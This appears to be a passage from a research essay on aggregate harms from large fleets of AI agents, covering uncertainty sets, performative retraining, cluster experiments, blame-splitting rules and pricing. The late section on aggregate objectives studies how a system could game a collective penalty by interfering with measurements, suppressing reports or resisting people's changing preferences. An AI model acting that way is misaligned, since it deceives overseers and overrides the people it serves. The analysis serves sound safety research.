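Collecting more data before the release can make this failure more likely. Shazman and colleagues suggest choosing r from domain knowledge or from statistical confidence intervals, which narrow as data accumulate. For a transition with two equally likely outcomes, a 95% interval extends about 0.05 either way after 400 observations and about 0.005 after 40,000. If r is 0.005, half a million copies are enough to move the environment outside the set.

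Researchers also try to shrink the set. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) uses Bayesian inference to choose the set's size and position, which gives better policies with the same formal guarantee. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) describes how, for a fixed amount of data, a smaller radius gives a tighter limit on the error but less confidence that the limit holds. That confidence applies to the environment that produced the data, before any copies were running in it.

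### A larger radius

The developer could set r to 0.1, which covers the whole shift. To see the drawback, suppose the agent can also buy prices from a licensed service. Buying them earns only 0.6 per step but carries no risk of a block, so it is worth 6 in total.

| Chance of a block per step | Value of collecting prices | Value of buying prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 6 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 6 |

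With r at 0.05, the guaranteed value of collecting is 6.9, so every copy collects and ends up with 5.3. With r at 0.1, that guaranteed value falls to 5.3, so every copy buys and gets 6. The larger radius is better for 10 million copies. But if only a thousand copies were running, the chance of a block would be 0.001%, and each copy that bought its prices would end up with almost 4 units less than if it had collected them. The right radius, like the right penalty weight for the gardens, depends on the size of the fleet.

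*Robust Successor Features* (2026) argues that planning for the worst case is too pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent. Some methods instead average over part of the uncertainty set. Averaging makes sense when the error could go either way, but it offers less protection when 10 million copies all push the environment toward the bad end of that set.

If the set of environments an agent is told to expect is still too small, an agent that adapts closely to that set can be worse prepared than one that adapts to it less. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) tested simulated agents with sets that excluded the true environment. As the true environment moved further from the set, performance tended to drop faster for the methods that adapt to the set.

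### Retraining the cautious agent

The developer could also measure the new environment and move the set of block probabilities to match. After the release, the developer measures a 10% chance of a block, so the new set runs from 5% to 15%. Collecting is worth 4.3 in the worst case, so the retrained copies all buy their prices instead. The automated traffic stops, and site operators relax their defenses. When the developer next tests the sites with a few copies, the chance of a block is back to zero. Collecting now has a guaranteed value of 6.9, and all 10 million copies go back to collecting.

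Each estimate was accurate when the developer made it, but became wrong because the developer sent the retrained policy to every copy at once. The two-valued example from Perdomo and colleagues never settles for the same reason.

The cycle would stop if 74% of the copies collected prices and the rest bought them. The chance of a block would then be 7.4% and both options would be worth 6, so retraining would leave the split unchanged. But the copies would average no more than if they all bought their prices. If only 32% collected, collecting would be worth 7.8 and the fleet would average about 6.6. That split would not last, because collecting would be worth more than buying and retraining would shift more copies to it.

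Retraining can also strengthen a harmful change without any visible swings. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. In the next round of training data, the death looks like evidence that the model was right.

Frequent retraining also gives attackers more opportunities to poison the data. Pollatos and colleagues studied retraining when some of the data are corrupt, for example when users feed a chatbot poisoned examples. With their method, the remaining error grows with the square root of the corrupt share, so halving that error requires removing three-quarters of the corrupt data.

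### A set that depends on the policy

A more direct solution is to let the uncertainty set depend on the deployed policy. For each share of copies that might collect prices, the developer would center the set on the chance of a block that share would produce. The developer could then compare policies for the whole fleet before releasing any, and choose the one in which 32% of copies collect prices.

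Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking whether a model is stable takes only data from its own deployment, but finding the optimal model usually means exploring how the data distribution changes across all possible models. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives an algorithm that does this gradually, by trying small variations of the current policy and estimating from the results which direction improves performance. Chen and Huang prove that it reaches an optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps, but only if the environment responds smoothly and the regularization is strong enough to outweigh the response.

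Lee and Zrnic suggest a practical way to compare two variations of a model by dividing the population into halves and giving each half a slightly different one. This works for the videos, where each viewer responds to their own recommendations, but not for the shopping agents, because both halves visit the same websites and face the same chance of a block. The half that collects more would earn more whenever collecting is more rewarding, and the comparison would not show that its extra traffic raises the chance of a block for everyone.

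A trial that runs the two versions in separate countries, on separate sites, would reveal that harm if the chance of being blocked rises smoothly with traffic. If operators start blocking only when automated traffic passes a threshold, the trial would show no harm until traffic in one country passed it.

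## Measuring and penalizing the impact of a whole deployment

If one copy of a garden assistant stays idle for a month, the water table ends up 0.0001 millimeters higher than it otherwise would. If the developer had never released the assistant, the water table would end up 100 millimeters higher. The second comparison uses a deployment-level baseline, a world in which the model was never released. An impact measured from that baseline includes what all the copies do and how they affect one another.

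### A world without the release

Armstrong and Levinstein give this baseline a precise meaning. They wanted "the AI was never switched on" to have a definite probability, even for an AI that its designers fully intend to use. In their setup, the switch-on signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI's impact is the difference between what one would expect of the world if the signal got through and if it didn't. If a single signal switched on the whole fleet, the same definition would give a baseline for the whole deployment.

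A footnote in the paper points out that if the signal failed, people would probably try again. Similarly, a company whose launch failed on Monday would launch on Tuesday, so the definition has to rule out a second attempt. It also has to specify what households do without the assistant, because watering by hand and using a competitor's product give different baselines. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a baseline in which every other AI system stays available, whereas a government that wants to know what AI has done to the region's water needs one with no such assistants at all.

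Nobody can observe either world once the assistant is released. Comparing the water table before and after the release doesn't isolate the assistant's effect, because a drought could have started in the same month. The missing world has to be estimated from places the assistant has reached less or not at all.

### Varying the share of users in each region

An ordinary trial would give the assistant to a random half of the households and compare them with the other half. But both halves draw on the same falling water supply, so the assistant can also affect the households that don't have it. Statisticians call this interference, and it could also occur between two versions of the shopping agent, since they would visit the same websites.

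Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, analyze a two-stage experiment that handles this. Researchers first divide people into clusters, such as villages, and randomly choose what share of each cluster will get the treatment. They then randomly choose the people. Some clusters get a share of zero and stand in for the missing world. Let Y(1, p) be the average outcome for treated people in a cluster where a share p gets the treatment, and Y(0, p) the average for their untreated neighbors. The total effect on the cluster is

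p · Y(1, p) + (1 − p) · Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0)

Suppose 200 valleys each have their own underground water, and a household without the assistant grows 100 kilograms of vegetables a year. The assistant adds 10 kilograms to its household's harvest. But it also uses more water, and if every household in a valley has an assistant, the falling water table reduces each household's harvest by 12 kilograms.

| Share of households with the assistant | Harvest with it | Harvest without it | Valley average |
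|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 107 | 97 | 99.5 |
| 50% | 104 | 94 | 99 |
| 75% | 101 | 91 | 98.5 |
| 100% | 98 | – | 98 |

Within any valley, households with the assistant grow 10 kilograms more than neighbors without it, so every ordinary trial would be a success. But the valley's average harvest falls as more households adopt the assistant.

An ordinary trial can miss a benefit too. Baird and colleagues give the example of deworming. Where worms are common, treated people soon catch them again from untreated neighbors, so the two groups look much the same, even though treating nearly everyone would work.

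The best-known experiment of this kind tested help with job hunting for young, educated people in France. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 235 local labor markets to offer the help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers. After eight months, unemployed people in the program were significantly more likely to have found a stable job than those outside it. But the gains didn't last, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of job seekers who got no help, so the program had very little net benefit.

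Experiments with AI products usually don't measure the impact of a whole deployment. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments at an online retailer in which sales rose, but acknowledges that customers may have shifted some purchases from other times or product categories. It also leaves open what would happen once competing platforms adopt similar tools.

The number of clusters matters more than the number of people when everyone in a cluster shares the outcome. Measuring a second household's well adds no new information about the valley's water table. Suppose the water table naturally varies with a standard deviation of 50 millimeters, and researchers assign 40 valleys to each of the five shares. The difference between two groups of valleys then has a standard error of about 11 millimeters. At the usual 5% significance level, researchers would have an 80% chance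 of detecting a fall of about 31 millimeters, which is well below the fleet's 100 millimeters.

With only two groups of 100 valleys, a fall of 20 millimeters would be enough. But that experiment couldn't show whether the harm rises steadily or begins at a threshold. Baird and colleagues prove that this tradeoff is general. Varying the treated share across clusters reveals how an effect depends on that share, but it makes the simple comparison with untreated clusters less precise.

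Few real deployments span 200 separate valleys. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) develops tests that remain valid with few clusters. It illustrates them with an experiment in Malawi that gave cash to different shares of schoolgirls in different areas. In some simulations based on that experiment, the conventional method rejected true limits on spillovers too often. One of the paper's tests checks whether the spillover on every untreated person stays within a chosen limit. A rejection means that the spillover exceeds the limit for at least one person, not necessarily on average.

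All of these methods assume that nothing spills over from one cluster to another. That is plausible for valleys with separate groundwater but not for web pages, which crawlers collect from everywhere. A stock exchange could bar trading agents from a random set of stocks, but the agents might then trade more in the remaining ones and make those look worse. An experiment of a few months will also measure only the beginning of the effect if the water table takes years to fall or a model's text takes a year to reach its successors.

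### What bans and staged releases have measured

Companies rarely randomize access to AI by region, so researchers have looked for events that approximate such an experiment. Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

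Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban in *Beyond Code*, but followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months. They estimated that the ban reduced productivity by 6.4%. They also report that a later version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study, which compared the four days before the ban with the four days after, found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of work. The estimated effect thus depends heavily on the period chosen.

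A ban shows what the world would be like without a product only if people don't get around the ban or switch to a substitute. Bonabi and colleagues checked for both and concluded that neither affected their results much. Three years later, users had far better substitutes. The US government made Anthropic withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used the model. During the suspension, about three-quarters of the code changes they submitted named Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 was a 1.4 percentage point increase in the share of changes accepted within a week, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

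This is a poor measure of quality, since more than nine in ten changes were accepted anyway, and in a sample from the study, the developers themselves had accepted 95% of the changes that went in. But the switch to Opus matters for any deployment-level baseline, because the suspension shows what happens without one model while almost as much AI is in use as before.

A staged release can also change the behavior of people who don't get access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws, to a small group of large American firms through Project Glasswing. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the excluded firms.

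Independent researchers who look for software flaws for rewards had no access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on software from the firms with access reported 57% fewer flaws in it, and about two and a half times as many as before in other companies' software. More of them also received credit for flaws in Chinese products. Any extra flaws they found there raised the numbers in the comparison group, so the gap between the groups would understate the effect of access.

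A staged release also loses its control group as access expands. On June 2 Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organizations without naming them, so Mosk had to end the comparison with other non-Chinese firms in May. The excluded firms also used AI, so the estimates measure the effect of access to Mythos relative to weaker tools.

### Dividing the total among the agents

Even with a good estimate of the total harm, a developer still has to decide how much to penalize each agent in training. The simplest choice is to penalize every agent for the whole total, and some developers do the same with rewards. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training for organizations of language-model agents in which every agent receives the same collective reward. Careful and careless agents then get the same penalty or reward, as with the fixed baseline for the gardens.

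A difference reward isolates one agent's contribution. If H is the harm done by a group, agent i's penalty is

H(everyone) − H(everyone except i)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for rewards that replaces the agent with a default agent instead of removing it. Both versions hold everyone else's behavior fixed.

An example with three warehouse robots shows where this fails. People can still get through a corridor when one robot is carrying a large shelf along it, but two large shelves block it and cause 12 units of harm. A third adds no harm. If all three robots carry large shelves, removing any one of them leaves the corridor blocked, so each robot's penalty is 12 − 12 = 0. If the third robot carries a small shelf instead, removing either of the others would clear the corridor. Those two robots then each get a penalty of 12, for a total of twice the harm.

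The Shapley value, the average of what an agent adds over every order of arrival, avoids both errors:

φ(i) = Σ [ s!(n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ H(S with i) − H(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that excludes agent i, where s is the size of S and n is the number of agents. With three large shelves, the second robot to arrive always blocks the corridor. Each robot arrives second in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a penalty of 4, and the total is exactly 12.

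Penalty shares that add up correctly don't always produce the right behavior. Suppose taking a detour lowers a robot's reward by 3. With three large shelves in the corridor, a robot that takes the detour avoids a penalty of 4, so one leaves. The other two then face penalties of 6 each, so another leaves, and the corridor is clear. But if the detour lowers the reward by 5, no robot will leave first, since it would avoid a penalty of only 4. The corridor stays blocked and the harm is 12, although two detours would have cleared it for a total loss of 10.

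With a hundred different robots, there are also about 10³⁰ groups to compare, too many for an exact calculation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar problem with much simpler comparisons. Working out what a team of language models would have produced without one member can mean generating long texts again, so the method reuses outputs already generated during training where it can.

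*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) found that removing one agent at a time identified the bottlenecks in AI teams as well as methods that try many combinations, with much less computation. A bottleneck is an agent that the team can't do without, so removing it makes a visible difference. The three robots are the opposite case, because the harm would remain if any one of them were removed. The finding therefore gives little reason to rely on the method in such cases.

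### Robots that are harmless alone

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) noted that research had concentrated on single agents, and that groups of agents would need a way to identify whose actions caused a side effect. Rustagi and Saisubramanian developed RECON, a four-step method for doing this with robots that cause little or no trouble alone.

1. Each robot plans its own task and ignores side effects.
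2. A central monitor calculates the harm that all the plans would do together.
3. If the harm exceeds a tolerance, the monitor divides it among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again, putting its task first and its share of the blame second.

The third step asks how low the harm could have been if one robot had changed only the relevant things under its control. For the corridor, that means the size of its shelf and not its position. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the robot's raw score is

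b = ½ × (worst possible harm + actual harm − lowest harm the robot could have achieved)

Each robot's penalty is its share of the total raw score, multiplied by the actual harm. With three large shelves, no robot could have cleared the corridor alone, so each scores ½ × (12 + 12 − 12) = 6 and gets a third of the harm. The term for the worst possible harm keeps the scores from being zero, but it also gives some blame to a robot that did nothing wrong.

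| Rule | Three large shelves: each robot | Two large shelves and a small one: each large | Two large shelves and a small one: the small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole harm to everyone | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| RECON | 4 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

The penalties in the third step apply to the robots' original plans. When several robots change their plans at once, they may all move to the same second corridor and block it. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore trained a predictor that extends the penalties to situations the robots haven't yet been in. With the predictor, the penalties cut the two delivery robots' side effects by about three-quarters, while difference rewards barely helped. The paper describes no such predictor for the difference rewards, so we can't tell from this test how much of the improvement came from dividing the blame.

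The simulations separate the two better. They covered underwater robots collecting samples near coral, robots cooking soup near garbage bins, and robots carrying shelves through corridors. RECON did less harm than the alternatives in all three, with or without the predictor, even when only half of the robots changed their plans. With 100 robots, the basic version took between 4 minutes and about three and a half hours, depending on the task. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots, and at that rate the slowest task would take nearly four years with a million robots.

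RECON also depends on conditions that a worldwide fleet may not meet. The monitor needs information on what every robot is doing and how much harm each combination does, and the robots have to cooperate. Because the task comes first, a robot avoids blame only when doing so doesn't worsen its performance on its own task, unless the designer allows some slack. In the corridor example, a robot with no slack wouldn't take even the detour that costs 3.

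Later work has tried to keep the penalties local. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) scales each agent's penalty by its estimated responsibility and calculates how large the penalty must be to keep the group's harm below a target. In its simulations, harm stayed within limits without a large loss in overall performance, but the method still requires someone to estimate each agent's responsibility.

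### Budgets and prices

Dividing up past harm is unnecessary if a developer can limit or charge for its cause directly. In the earlier example of a million gardens in one region, watering each garden is worth between 0 and 0.02 units, and harm is the square of the fall in the water table. We also assume that rain refills the ground each month. The best outcome was to water the half of the gardens where watering is worth most, which lowers the water table by 50 millimeters.

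A shared budget could enforce that limit. If the developer allows 50 millimeters a month and the first half-million requests use it up, a random half of the gardens will get water. Watering them produces 5,000 units of benefit and 2,500 units of harm, for a net benefit of 2,500. If instances could trade their shares of the budget, those serving the more valuable gardens would buy them, and the net benefit would be 5,000.

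A price gives the same result without trading. Like the linear penalty, it charges each instance λ for every millimeter it lowers the water table. With λ at 100, the charge for one garden is 0.01. Each instance can calculate its charge from the price and its own water use, without calculating what the other copies are doing.

The two methods give different results when the fleet grows unexpectedly. Suppose the number of households doubles. At a fixed price of 100, a million gardens get water and the water table falls by 100 millimeters, for a net benefit of 5,000. A fixed budget of 50 millimeters, with trading, gives a net benefit of 6,250. The highest possible net benefit is about 6,670, at a price of 133.

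The developer could find that price without counting the households, because the right price is always twice the fall in the water table. But if the developer sets each month's price to twice the previous month's fall, the price for a fleet of a million never settles, because all the copies react to the new price at once, as the shopping agents did to retraining. A price of 1 leads to a fall of 99.5 millimeters, which raises the price to 199. That almost stops the watering and brings the price back to 1. If the developer instead moves the price only halfway toward twice the fall each month, it goes from 1 to 100 in one step and stays there. If the number of households then doubles, the price moves to 150, 125 and 137.5, and eventually settles at about 133.

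This requires an assistant that takes the current penalty weight λ as an input. A developer would have to train it with many values of λ, rather than one fixed value, so that it responds correctly to each.

Some effects are harder to penalize than water use. The similarity of bedtime stories can't be measured from one story alone, but a monitor could report how many other users have received the same story and penalize the tenth copy for the nine matching pairs it creates. For trading agents, the penalty would have to change within seconds. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang, 2026) applies the idea of congestion to AI-generated content as a whole. In its economic model, producing content costs almost nothing, but more of it makes good content harder to find. If that effect is strong, welfare first rises with AI use and then falls. Zhang concludes that governments should manage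 the congestion caused by outputs instead of regulating inputs. This conclusion is based on theory, and the strength of the effect has not been measured.

### An objective that includes the aggregate

The most serious objection to a collective penalty is that a system trained to keep an aggregate within limits may learn to control it. Penalizing a system for a region's total water use, rather than penalizing each instance only for its own, gives the system a reason to influence the total. It could lower the measured total by saving water, by turning off other people's taps, or by interfering with the measurements.

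*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how easily a training method can expose such an incentive. An incentive exists if some behavior would improve performance. It is hidden if the learner would never discover this, for example because it is trained only on immediate results. The paper's experiments test whether adding an outer layer of training reveals these hidden incentives.

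In one test, a learner repeatedly plays a game against its own previous choice, cooperating or defecting each round. Defecting always adds half a point in the current round but subtracts one point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers wanted the learner to optimize only for the current round, so the intended behavior is to defect. Cooperation here represents any way of sacrificing performance now to get an easier environment later.

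A simple learner trained on immediate rewards defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners run in parallel and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate even though no learner's reward had changed, because this process kept the learners that happened to have made their own future easier.

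The next experiment simulated a news service whose recommendations affect which articles users like and which users stay. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the user base faster. The effect appeared only in systems that had reached about 60% accuracy, which suggests that weak systems can't exploit the incentive. Users always change somewhat in this simulation because of how it is designed, so it is evidence about what speeds up the change, not about how much real services change their users.

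A staged release can become an outer layer of this kind. Suppose a developer tries twenty versions of the garden assistant in twenty valleys, keeps the versions with the smallest measured fall in the water table, and repeats this every month. If the measurements come from households' own reports, selection will favor versions whose owners happen to report fewer dry wells, even if nobody designed those versions to discourage reports and no copy has that goal. The same experiment creates no selection pressure if the developer uses it only to measure the effect of a release.

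Krueger and colleagues propose rotating N learners among N copies of the environment. Each learner moves to a different copy after every step, so any benefit from changing a copy goes to the next learner. In the simple tests, rotation brought the unwanted behavior close to the level seen without an outer layer, though cooperation still reached 20% in some of the smallest populations. Rotation didn't work in the news simulation.

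Rotation assumes that the copies of the environment don't affect one another. This holds for valleys with separate groundwater but not for gardens in one valley, where a learner that moves to the next garden still draws on the same water and still benefits from having raised its level. If the outer layer only ranks learners against each other, this benefit cancels out because all of them receive it. A collective penalty rewards improvement in the total, so the benefit counts in full.

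A penalty on aggregate drift gives the system an incentive to preserve people's preferences. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this from having no incentive to change those preferences, which they usually prefer because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument. If the people in a valley decided to plant orchards and use more water, the system would have a reason to resist.

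A price per unit of water weakens this incentive. One instance can't noticeably lower the price, so it gains nothing by interfering with its neighbors. But the fleet as a whole would still benefit from a lower price, and an outer layer that selects among versions of the fleet could reward one that inflates the water table measurements.

### Fleets from competing developers

So far one developer has controlled every copy. Suppose instead that several developers of equal size serve the million gardens, and each sets λ based only on the harm its own fleet would do if no other fleet existed.

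| Developers | λ each sets | Gardens watered | Gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 2 | 67 | 67% | 4,444 |
| 5 | 33 | 83% | 2,778 |
| 10 | 18 | 91% | 1,653 |

With ten developers, each fleet is responsible for a tenth of a large problem, but that tenth is treated as a small problem. A per-episode penalty has the same flaw, to a greater degree, when there are a million instances.

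The developers could correct it without sharing any data. They all see the same water table, so each could set its penalty to twice the total fall, and they would all arrive at a penalty of 100. But a developer that sets a lower penalty can win the customers whose gardens the others leave dry. If every refused household switches to the one company that never refuses, the water table falls by the full 100 millimeters again. A company that withdrew its assistant would then measure almost no effect, which is the backup problem on a larger scale.

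When a harm is overdetermined, so that withdrawing any single deployment would not prevent it, even an honest deployment-level baseline can attribute it to no one. For example, if three companies each send one large shelf through the corridor, each can correctly show that the corridor would still be blocked without its own robots. The harm appears only in a comparison that removes all three fleets, which no single company can run.

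A regulator could measure and penalize the total impact, or charge all the companies the same price per unit of effect, so that no company gains customers by ignoring the total. For water use, this requires a meter on every pump. For text on the web, someone would first have to work out which company's model wrote each page.
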